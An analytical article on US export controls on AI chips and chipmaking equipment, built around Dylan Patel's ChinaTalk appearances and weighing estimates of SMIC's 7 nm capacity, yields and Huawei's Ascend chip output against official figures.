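# Dylan Patel on ChinaTalk: the dispute over US chip export controls and China's AI computing power

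## The export controls and Patel's appearances on ChinaTalk

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful artificial-intelligence chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has revised the rules repeatedly, often to close gaps that sellers and Chinese buyers had found in the previous version. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, supports the aim of the rules but has for years criticized how the government pursues it. He has made much of this criticism on ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's podcast and newsletter.

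### Patel, Schneider and SemiAnalysis

Schneider previously worked at Kwai, a Chinese video company, at the hedge fund Bridgewater and at the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy (Schneider, 2023, *ChinaTalk*). As host, he takes positions on the controls himself. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), he graded the rules BIS issued in December 2024 no higher than C+ and argued that effective controls are fairly simple to write if the government backs them with billion-dollar fines. No guest on the relevant episodes came from BIS, Nvidia or a company that makes chip equipment. The disagreements on the show are mostly between people who want the controls to work and differ over the details.

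Patel started SemiAnalysis as a blog, as he recounted on another podcast, Latent Space. SemiAnalysis says it now has a newsletter with more than 318,000 subscribers, sells data models that track the chip supply chain product by product, and does consulting. Its careers page lists customers including hedge funds, private equity firms, government agencies, the largest cloud companies and "neoclouds", younger firms that rent out AI chips. AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research* also lists a 2026 research partnership with Tema ETFs, which plans a suite of investment funds.

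Much of what Patel says rests on data that nobody outside his firm, SemiAnalysis, can inspect. The firm calls the public record on chips "thin" and offers to fill the gap with its own monitoring of factories and data centres. It sells its models, so it has a good commercial reason not to publish them in full. A listener can check some of Patel's claims against equipment makers' accounts or the work of TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, but has only his word for others. He does sometimes flag the weak ones. In 2023 he called a leaked figure for defects at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, "hearsay", and in 2025 he said he had not been able to validate a claim about wafers reaching Huawei.

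His clients also have a financial stake in the answers. A ban on machine sales would hurt equipment makers, and a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers would hurt cloud companies. That is a good reason to want a second source for his numbers, though it doesn't mean they are slanted. A hedge fund that trades on a wrong figure loses money and presumably stops paying for more.

### How an AI chip is made

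A chip begins as a disc of silicon, called a wafer, in a factory called a fab. A lithography machine prints a circuit pattern on the wafer with light. Other machines lay down thin films, etch away parts of them, clean the surface and measure the result, and the fab repeats the cycle until the circuit is complete. The process takes thousands of steps. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates advanced lithography, while American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron supply most of the other advanced machines.

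Manufacturers label each generation of process in nanometres (nm). The number no longer measures a length, but a smaller one means a more advanced process. The newest lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and have never been allowed into China. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) but can still make advanced chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, used a DUV model called the 1980i for its 7 nm process. Patel stressed this in October 2023, in the transcript that Pagoda Capital News (2023) posted as *New Export Controls!*, because ASML was then saying it could still sell the 1980i to China.

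Chipmaking tools other than lithography machines are harder to restrict for advanced chips alone. Doug O'Laughlin, who then wrote the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, explained why in a September 2023 conversation published as *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023). Lithography determines how fine a chip's pattern is, and most of the tools that a fab buys for older chips also work on newer ones. A supplier that sells a deposition tool for 28 nm production therefore has little more than the customer's assurance that the tool won't be used for newer chips. Governments can also restrict the spare parts, tuning and repair that the machines need for years after the sale.

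The manufacturer cuts the finished wafer into dies, each a single piece of silicon. Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip has one main processor die and the 910C has two, so a given supply of good dies makes half as many 910Cs as 910Bs. A Chinese company that cannot get enough dies at home may try to order them from a foreign fab, and BIS also regulates that trade.

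An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking memory dies. Patel estimated in December 2024 that HBM accounted for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia H100, and that its share was rising. Packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one component. If a rule covered only the finished component, a buyer could import the pieces and package them in China.

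The finished chips come last, and go into servers and then into data centres. Analysts add up different models in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Smugglers can carry chips over a border, but a Chinese firm can also rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the user of an AI chip can connect to it from anywhere.

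### The rules since 2022

BIS mostly controls exports by requiring a licence for a sale, then deciding how readily to grant it. Some licence requirements depend on the product and its destination. These need a numerical threshold, and a manufacturer can design a chip to fall just below it. Other requirements depend on the buyer. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled US goods to organisations on the Entity List, but Patel complained in 2023 that a listed company could order through a new shell company. BIS also restricts sales by intended use, and these restrictions depend heavily on what the seller knows about the customer.

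Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, US export controls apply to some foreign products made with American technology. In 2020 the US used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei on American machines.

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment rules were aimed at processors of about 14 nm and finer. The chip rules covered only products with both high computing speed and high chip-to-chip communication speed, so Nvidia reduced the communication speed and sold China the A800 and H800.

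A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by restricting chips based on their computing speed and their speed relative to chip area. It also required licences for exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Patel called the chip rules "near perfect" but thought the equipment rules were badly flawed.

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, which restricted HBM for the first time and brought far more foreign-made equipment under US law. The rule exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands because those countries run their own controls. BIS also added about 140 companies to the Entity List at the same time.

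The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy none, and all other countries faced conditions and a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each, with separate allowances for approved data-centre operators. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

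No full replacement followed for eighteen months, during which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both tightened and loosened the controls. Patel credited the administration in April 2025 with banning the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It limits shipments of each such product to half the quantity that goes to US customers. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters that they still needed licences to sell to Chinese-owned companies in other countries (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

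The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. It also covers remote access by requiring a licence when an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to around 760 H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

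Equipment has received much less attention. In ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* (2026), Schneider saw "basically zero movement" on it under Trump. A September 2025 rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed companies might have helped with shell companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

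### The episodes

The table gives the episodes that bear most directly on the controls. A dash means that no date is available.

| Subject | Guests | Recorded | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's phone chip | Patel, O'Laughlin | Week before the transcript | — | 18 September 2023 |
| The revised rules of October 2023 | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon Y | — | 18 October 2023 | 20 October 2023 |
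| Biden's last equipment and memory rules | Patel, Greg Allen | 2 December 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 3 December 2024 |
| The diffusion rule | Patel, Heim, Jimmy Goodrich, Chris Miller | — | 14 January 2025 | Undated |
| Huawei's new AI system, and tariffs | Patel, O'Laughlin | — | 19 April 2025 | 21 April 2025 |
| Nvidia and the Gulf states | Patel, O'Laughlin, Jon Y | — | 29 May 2025 | — |
| Nvidia after Jensen Huang, and bills in Congress | Patel, Jordan Nanos | — | 13 November 2026 | — |

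Jon Y runs Asianometry, a newsletter and video channel about the chip industry. Allen works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Goodrich advises RAND, and Miller wrote the history *Chip War*. Nanos works at SemiAnalysis. O'Laughlin was also working there by April 2025, so his agreement with Patel from then on is not independent support.

The dates matter because several of these conversations are first reactions. Schneider opened the October 2023 episode by calling it irresponsible to record so soon. The published transcript includes a bracketed correction noting that ASML first said the new rules did not restrict the 1980i, then told investors to expect to lose at least 10% of its Chinese sales.

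The September 2023, October 2023 and December 2024 transcripts are partly behind a paywall. The paid portions include some of the most relevant material, such as the September 2023 discussion of what BIS and its allies should do next and Patel's and Allen's December 2024 advice to the incoming commerce secretary. The free text therefore covers more of the problems Patel sees than of the solutions he proposes. *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, ChinaTalk's April 2025 transcript, has a block of written analysis about HBM in the middle of Patel's spoken answer, so readers quoting it need to check which words are his.

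Patel has been on the show many other times. He joined a 2023 panel on chip subsidies and the October 2022 controls, and ChinaTalk's feed lists a SemiAnalysis review of the year's chip stories on 26 November 2024 and several more general episodes between February and June 2025. He, O'Laughlin and Jon Y are also the regulars on ChinaTalk's recurring chip programme, Transistor Radio. The November 2026 episode is his latest appearance in the feed. Three days later, Schneider recorded another episode on the new BIS rule, with two former Biden officials instead of Patel.

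### The two positions

US officials argue that the controls are meant to keep China's output of advanced chips small and its technology behind, and that both remain so. They do not claim that the controls have no gaps. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarises the official aim in 2023 as limiting China's ability to buy or make high-end chips of military importance. That aim would justify focusing on plants that make advanced chips and leaving ordinary production alone. When the Financial Times asked in 2024 how many Huawei-linked plants were missing from the Entity List, an official would say only that the controls focused on advanced production. Another person told the newspaper that some of the plants were not yet running, so their purpose was unclear.

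Patel thinks this gets the order wrong. A fab buys its machines first and makes chips later, so a government that waits for the chips has already let the machines through. He also objects to restricting a few items at a time, comparing the problem to a jigsaw in which China can remake one missing piece but not a hundred out of two hundred. In April 2025 he said Washington should have banned equipment before it turned to the H20. He does not want every gap closed, though. According to the listing for his November 2026 appearance in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* (2026) feed, he backs the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales and servicing of DUV machines, but considers the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) a mistake. The episode covered the argument that renting chips to Chinese firms earns money for American companies and leaves them with a kill switch. Some of SemiAnalysis's cloud clients would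 profit from that policy, while equipment makers would lose a large part of their Chinese business under the MATCH Act.

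## Whether the equipment rules held back SMIC

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. SMIC had made the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a process it calls N+2, which is roughly equivalent to other manufacturers' 7 nm processes. Both companies were on the Entity List, and 7 nm was well beyond the 14 nm threshold in the October 2022 equipment rules.

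### What Raimondo claimed

At a House hearing on 19 September, the Republican congressman Darrell Issa told Raimondo that the launch had "bushwhacked" her. She said the announcement had upset her. According to the House transcript, she said the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale".

Her claim was strictly about what the US government knew, and she put no number on "scale". The Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023) took her to mean enough chips for China to keep up with the United States. On that reading she had a decent case, because one phone chip shows that a process works, but not how many wafers SMIC can run in a month, how many dies it discards, or how much public money covers the losses.

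The chip did not greatly surprise people in the industry. A DUV machine cannot print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip in one exposure, but a fab can split the pattern over several aligned exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Van Gerven made this point the same week in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*. The extra exposures take time and create more chances for error, so a fab that uses this technique can make good chips but may struggle to make them cheaply.

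Raimondo sounded less reassuring a few weeks later. In October she told a Senate committee that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and that her department needed "different tools" and more resources for enforcement, according to The Standard's *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt*.

### How SMIC got its machines

Patel thought the rules had barely affected SMIC. In the September 2023 conversation that Zhang and Schneider published, he argued that the rules didn't restrict any machine Intel had needed for its equivalent process. The important machine was ASML's 1980i, which SMIC could import freely, along with improved versions that TSMC hadn't had for its own 7 nm process. Patel said in October that he had predicted in January, before the phone appeared, that SMIC would reach 7 nm this way.

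He thought the Entity List did little to restrict other equipment. He said Lam Research would tell anyone who asked that some of its Chinese customers were now on the list, but that ten new companies had appeared and were building fabs. In his view, some of these were real businesses and some were passing tools to SMIC. SMIC could also apply for licences under its own name, he said, and BIS was handing them out "like candy". It could order a tool for 28 nm production and use it for 7 nm.

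A supplier's engineers might notice what a fab is making. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, sells service contracts with most of its machines, so its staff help customers tune them. Patel gave the example of a customer wanting help depositing copper lines at a 36-nanometre pitch. TSMC used that pitch at 7 nm and nobody uses it at 14 nm, so the engineer ought to know which process the fab is running. In 2023 Patel allowed that the toolmakers might not know. By December 2024 he was saying that they "definitely understand" and avoid putting it in writing. That is a serious accusation, and he offered no document or witness to support it.

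Readers can check Patel's point about the 1980i against ASML's statements, but he gave no count of licences, and his account of the shell companies rests on industry talk. Ten Republican members of Congress were nonetheless worried enough to ask the Commerce Department that September to list every subsidiary of Huawei and SMIC.

Schneider compared the supply chain to a Jenga tower. Patel instead compared it to a jigsaw with too few pieces missing, and he favored broad restrictions as a result. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) proposed restricting more than a dozen categories at once, including DUV machines and their servicing, light-sensitive chemicals, masks, measuring equipment and tool components.

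The jigsaw analogy is weakest for lithography, the piece Washington has withheld longest. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that Chinese lithography makers have made no significant progress, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. But SMIC reached 7 nm by buying older foreign machines that were still on sale, not by building its own EUV machine. That is a different failure of the controls from the one the analogy describes, and a simpler one to fix.

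### How much could SMIC make?

Patel's firm also tried to quantify "scale". Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 advanced DUV machines by mid-2024. They assumed that each machine could expose about 165 wafer layers an hour, half of ASML's stated rate, and that each wafer needed 60 exposures. Fifteen machines running for a 720-hour month would complete about 30,000 wafers.

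Assuming that the machines never stop overstates output, since no fab runs that way, but counting all 60 layers understates it, because only about 40 are critical according to the article. The main weakness is the number of machines, which was hearsay. On ChinaTalk in October, Patel gave a lower figure of 20,000 wafers a month, which he attributed to China analysts he had spoken to, according to the transcript from Pagoda Capital News.

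TSMC had made more than 100,000 7 nm wafers a month with the original 1980i. Even by Patel's numbers, SMIC was on course for a fifth to a third of that. That would be enough for a lot of phones but still small by the standard the Examiner had read into Raimondo's testimony.

### The yield argument

Capacity is measured in wafers, so the number of working chips also depends on yield, which some commentators put at 10% for SMIC. Patel thought that was nonsense. He had a leaked figure for SMIC's defect density, which his firm published as about 0.14 flaws per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's. He also had images from TechInsights' teardown, in which the metal lines and transistor fins looked straight rather than wavy. Benchmark scores that owners posted online differed little from one phone to another, whereas an earlier Qualcomm chip, made on a low-yield Samsung process, had varied by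 as much as 10%.

None of this evidence is strong, as Patel admitted. TechInsights took apart a chip that had already passed Huawei's tests, so it could hardly have found the defective ones. The small variation between phones may mean that SMIC makes uniform chips, or that Huawei throws away every slow one, which a subsidised company can afford to do for a while. The leak is the only evidence that includes a number, and Patel called it hearsay.

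Still, the number is useful for seeing what would follow if it were right. The simplest textbook model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random. If the average is D defects per square centimetre, a die of area A receives A × D of them on average, and the probability that it receives none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

The table illustrates the formula with a phone die of about 1.07 square centimetres and an AI die of about 6.65. Its figures are not measurements of SMIC's output.

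| Defects per square cm | Phone die | AI die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (half the leaked figure, for TSMC) | 93% | 63% |
| 0.14 (the leaked figure for SMIC) | 86% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 81% | 26% |

In the model, yield falls exponentially with die area, so a defect rate that barely matters for a phone chip ruins most of the large AI dies. Doubling the rate from 0.07 to 0.14 lowers the phone die's yield by 7 percentage points and the AI die's by 24. Success with phone chips is therefore poor evidence of success with AI chips. The model leaves out chips that work but run too slowly, which Patel considered the larger source of loss in the industry. It also leaves out the common practice of switching off a damaged part of a large chip and selling the rest.

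By the same formula, the pessimists' 10% yield on a die the size of a phone chip would require more than two defects per square centimetre, about 15 times the leaked figure. Patel was probably right to reject that yield, unless most of the loss came from chips that worked but ran too slowly. A wafer holds roughly 600 dies of this size, so at 81% yield his figure of 20,000 wafers a month would supply chips for nearly ten million phones a month. If that capacity figure was anywhere near correct, SMIC could make 7 nm phone chips at scale.

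Even in 2023, his firm was more cautious about large dies, for which it expected SMIC to need about two more years. The 2023 article was subtitled "US Sanctions Have Failed" and denied that the controls were limiting China's capability or capacity. A year later, the firm had moved somewhat closer to the official view. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote that the controls "have slowed progress in China", put the gap in advanced processors at about five years, and reported rumours of poor yields, especially on large dies. They also described SMIC's next process, N+3, as about 6 nm, whereas the 2023 article had called it a coming "5nm".

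### Plants that were not on the list

Patel's main complaint in December 2024 was therefore that the rules were becoming less effective. On the episode that Welch and Schneider published, he said that China's share of the big toolmakers' sales had risen from around 30% before the controls to the high 40s, peaking at 49% at some companies. Chinese buyers had panicked in October 2022, then found gaps in the rules and bought as much as they could.

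Many of the buyers were plants that BIS had not listed. SMIC said its newer fabs in Beijing, Tianjin and Shanghai would make only 28 nm and older chips, and those fabs faced no restriction beyond the rules on intended use. In one case, an automated overhead track called a "wafer bridge" linked a listed SMIC building to an unlisted one, so the two operated as a single factory but were legally separate. The December 2024 rule added language about such connections, though Allen doubted it would be easy to apply.

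Huawei had copied the method. According to Patel and colleagues, an unlisted start-up called Pengjin was building across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips in Huawei's network. They estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing two years earlier. Outsiders can't reproduce that estimate, but members of Congress were making a similar complaint. In an October 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, posted by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, they accused Huawei of trying to conceal its role in plants that still relied on a large amount of American equipment.

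Patel used TSMC to argue that BIS should not wait for a plant to make advanced chips before listing it. TSMC would be buying machines in 2025 for 2 nm chips that would not reach an iPhone until 2026. If TSMC were Chinese and Washington waited to see the chips before listing it, the machines would already have arrived.

Allen, who was generally kinder to BIS, agreed with him here. He compared a court, which presumes that an American accused of spying is innocent until the government proves otherwise, with a counterintelligence office, which can withdraw a suspect's security clearance without waiting for proof, because by then the secrets are gone. BIS treats Huawei's plants as a court would. Allen thinks it had both good and bad reasons for this, but he wants it to act like the counterintelligence office. The comparison seems apt, since a foreign factory has no more right to American machines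 than an employee has to a clearance. However, some of the plants really will make ordinary chips, and under Allen's approach their suppliers would lose that business too.

Relying on technical thresholds instead can also go wrong for BIS, as it did with the memory maker CXMT, which was Applied Materials' biggest Chinese customer. In 2022 BIS restricted equipment for memory chips with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating features) of 18 nanometres or less. Patel said on the podcast that CXMT had a 17 nm process and simply relabelled it 18.5. According to an article his firm published five weeks earlier, BIS instead changed how it calculated half-pitch in 2023, which put the unchanged process above the 18 nm limit, and CXMT renamed it 19 nm to match. If the article is right, much of the blame belongs to whoever drafted the new method.

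The December 2024 rule replaced this test with physical measurements, including the size of a memory cell. Allen found it "baffling" that the rule cut off China's foreign supply of HBM but still left CXMT off the Entity List. In January 2025 the Defense Department named CXMT a Chinese military company, a label that does not itself restrict exports.

Patel also pointed to a gap in the rules for equipment made outside the United States. American toolmakers had expanded production in Malaysia and Singapore, and until December 2024 Lam could ship some equipment to China from Malaysia that it could not ship from the United States, as long as no American took part. The new rule extended US law to such shipments. Even so, Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei's analysis of Chinese customs data, reports that China imported $3.4 billion of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia in 2025, more than double the 2024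 figure, and $5.7 billion from Singapore. These totals do not separate advanced tools from older ones that remain legal, so they are stronger evidence that production moved offshore than that companies evaded the controls.

### Did the buying stop?

On the same episode, Allen said equipment limits were keeping SMIC from making as many 7 nm chips as it wanted. He gave no figure, but the claim fits SemiAnalysis's written view at the time. It is also compatible with most of what Patel said about gaps in the rules, since a company can evade them regularly and still end up with fewer machines than it would have bought in an open market.

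He also expected Chinese purchases to fall within a year or two, whatever Washington did. Customers had already bought three to five years' worth of equipment, and ASML was reporting that its Chinese customers were receiving machines faster than they could install them. Patel disagreed, arguing that in earlier rounds Chinese buying had stayed high for longer than market demand could explain because the state's priorities lasted for years.

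The toolmakers' later accounts allow a partial check. Applied's figures come from Fortune (2025) for the quarter to January 2025, a MarketBeat (2025) transcript for October 2025, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026) for the two July quarters. The dollar amounts for January 2024 and both July quarters were calculated from the shares and totals, using Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026) for July.

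| Applied Materials, quarter ending | China's share of revenue | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 45% | about $2.9 billion |
| January 2025 | 31% | $2.2 billion |
| July 2025 | 35% | about $2.6 billion |
| October 2025 | 25% | — |
| July 2026 | 28% | about $2.6 billion |

Allen was right that Chinese purchases would fall. Applied's sales to China dropped by a quarter in the year to January 2025, and China's share of its revenue never returned to 45% in the quarters shown. But those sales then recovered somewhat, and in the July 2026 quarter they were about the same as a year earlier. China's share fell over that year only because Applied's revenue elsewhere grew quickly. A buyer with five years of machines in storage would presumably have cut back more, so Patel has been closer to right about the amount of money so far.

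ASML's figures vary more. China accounted for 27% of its sales in the second quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third, according to the Taipei Times (2025), close to the 46% O'Laughlin had complained about two years before. ASML then forecast a significant fall in Chinese sales for 2026. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) puts ASML's total sales for the third quarter of 2026 at €11.7 billion. At that level, a Chinese share of about a fifth would be worth roughly as much as the 42% was a year earlier, so China's percentage could again fall while sales there held steady.

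The companies also disagree about causes. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, blamed "multiple trade rule changes" for shrinking the part of the Chinese market Applied could sell to. Allen had predicted a decline regardless of the controls. Heise's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML attributed the earlier surge to a backlog from before 2022, when the company had "underserved" Chinese customers. All three causes may have contributed, and national sales totals don't show the effect of each. They also don't show whether a machine went to SMIC's 7 nm lines or to a maker of memory or car chips.

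The Dutch government took over licensing of the 1980i in September 2024. This did not ban the machine, and in October 2025 Heise still listed the 1980Di, an improved version, among the models ASML could sell to China. The MATCH Act, which is still a bill, would impose the kind of DUV limits that Patel's firm proposed in September 2023.

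## How many AI chips Huawei can make

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). He said most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. He also warned against a "false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

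*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by Patel's firm, estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. That is about four times the 200,000 figure, which the report called "significantly off the mark". The report came out in September, five months after Patel's April episode of ChinaTalk. Patel could not have been answering Kessler on the podcast, because Kessler had not yet testified.

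### What Patel said in April

Patel told ChinaTalk that TSMC had made most of the dies in Huawei's current chips and SMIC had made the rest. He said Huawei had also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that more was still reaching China attached to cheap, simple chips that the rules allowed. His firm later said it believed this route had closed after the firm exposed the trade. He also said SMIC could produce millions of Ascend chips even if its yield reached only "a paltry 20%", because foreign companies were still selling it advanced machines.

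Patel was most impressed by Huawei's new system, the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks with about 6,000 optical transceivers. He compared it with Nvidia's NVL72, a single rack of 72 newer chips. He said Huawei's system draws 550 kilowatts and Nvidia's 140, but he summarized this as "2-3x the power to achieve 2-3x the performance", which makes the two systems sound equally efficient. On his figures, Huawei's system draws about 3.9 times as much power, so it needs between 1.3 and 2 times as much electricity for the same computing.

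The slip barely affects his argument, because he thinks China can easily build the extra power supply. Chips are harder to get. In a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2025) pointed out that Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's. All 653,000 of the 910Cs in the September estimate would fill about 1,700 Huawei systems, and Kessler's 200,000 would fill about 520.

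### Dies, memory and wafers

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. At two dies per chip, these could make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. They also counted 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs. Even if nearly half of those were 910Cs, Huawei's shipments for 2024 and 2025 together would contain about 2.2 million dies. Huawei could have made all of those chips from the TSMC dies, even after losing a fifth of the dies in packaging.

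Huawei presumably used some SMIC dies as well. But the estimate of 805,000 chips is not by itself evidence that SMIC was making AI chips in large numbers.

China's stock of memory would be enough for slightly more chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM. Each 910C uses eight, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

SMIC's contribution depends on how many wafers it gives to Ascend and how many dies work. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. With 20,000 wafers a month and Patel's 20% yield, a year's output would be

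20,000 × 80 × 0.20 × 12 ≈ 3.8 million good dies,

or enough for 1.9 million 910Cs. Patel's April claim is therefore reasonable arithmetic, provided that SMIC really does set aside that many wafers. The September report says that at most 20,000 wafers a month are needed to produce "millions of Ascend die per month", which cannot be right. With no defects at all, 20,000 wafers would hold only about 1.6 million dies. The authors probably meant per year.

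By the same calculation, at a 20% yield, SMIC could make the 400,000 dies needed for Kessler's figure of 200,000 910Cs from about 2,100 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have an advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If Kessler is right about domestic production, SMIC must have given Ascend a very small share of its wafers or had a yield well below 20%.

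Either is possible. Patel and colleagues themselves wrote that SMIC's yields were poor and that it gave Ascend a fairly low share of its capacity, because small phone processors were better business. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, said on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that even a 10% yield "could be right". The disagreement is about SMIC's yield and Ascend's share of its capacity, and SMIC publishes neither figure.

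### Did they count the same thing?

The later evidence supports Patel's firm on total shipments. The market research company IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). That is within 1% of the September estimate, but IDC's total covers every model and includes chips with foreign dies.

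Other estimates for the 910C are lower. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites people familiar with Huawei's plans, whose figures imply about 300,000 in 2025, with 200,000 for customers and about 100,000 for Huawei's own cloud business and possibly some state projects. They put the total supply for all Ascend chips at up to a million dies, including inventory. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, gives a JP Morgan estimate of 600,000 to 650,000 large dies made in China for Huawei that year.

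| Estimate for 2025 | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | Ascend production capacity | At most 200,000 chips |
| Bloomberg's sources | 910Cs | About 300,000 chips |
| Bloomberg's sources | Dies for all Ascends, including inventory | Up to 1 million dies |
| JP Morgan | Large dies made in China for Huawei | 600,000–650,000 dies |
| Patel and colleagues | Ascends shipped, including those with TSMC dies | 805,000 chips |
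| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's potential output | About 2.5 million dies |
| IDC | Huawei AI chips shipped in China | About 812,000 chips |

Some of the disagreement disappears when chips and dies are counted separately. If Huawei had a million dies and made 300,000 910Cs, which use two dies each, it would have 400,000 dies left for 910Bs. That makes 700,000 chips in total, not far below IDC's count. But the mix Patel and colleagues described, with 653,000 910Cs, would need nearly 1.5 million dies. They may have been right about the number of chips but overestimated the share that were 910Cs, in which case they overstated the computing power Huawei shipped.

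Kessler may also have been counting only what Huawei could make without its stockpiles. The dies JP Morgan estimated would be enough for 300,000 to 325,000 910Cs before packaging losses. The bank thought SMIC and its packagers took about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished 910C, so many of those dies would have reached customers only in 2026. If Kessler was excluding stockpiles, 200,000 is somewhat low but plausible.

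But Kessler didn't say so. He spoke of Ascend chips in general and said where they would be delivered, and Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) understandably reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000". A member of Congress who took this as the number of Ascends reaching Chinese companies would have been wrong by a factor of four.

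McGuire defended the official figure. He took Bloomberg's report to mean that Huawei was making 300,000 chips in 2025, which he thought was roughly similar to 200,000. The House Select Committee's letter partly supports him. It cites a TechInsights teardown that found TSMC dies and Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C, so even 300,000 probably overstates what China could make alone. But Bloomberg's figure covers only the 910C, and the evidence doesn't justify the committee's doubt that China could produce the chip at scale "or even at all".

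The remaining disagreement is about SMIC's output. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, about four times JP Morgan's figure. IDC's count doesn't show which forecast was closer, because all the chips it counted could have been made with Huawei's foreign dies.

### The month before the memory rule

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run short of HBM by the end of 2025, and did not think SMIC was the main constraint.

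On Welch and Schneider's December 2024 episode, Patel said China was buying about 30% of the HBM that Samsung sold. Allen explained that the new restrictions would still allow sales of HBM2, an older type, to direct buyers who did not plan to use it in AI chips. BIS gave sellers until 31 December, about a month, to comply fully.

Schneider thought the delay was odd and predicted "planes loaded with high-bandwidth memory" flying to China over the holidays. Patel defended the delay, saying that Nvidia could sell its chips elsewhere when Washington stopped it from selling certain ones to China, but Samsung could not do the same with its HBM2E because Nvidia, Google and Amazon had moved on to newer memory.

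Schneider was right to worry. Patel and colleagues later estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that one-month gap, more than half of China's total stockpile. That would be enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascends they expected Huawei to ship in 2025. Patel had described Samsung's problem fairly, but it was a poor reason to let the memory go to China. In April he blamed the government for telegraphing the ban for nine months, and that warning probably made the stockpile larger.

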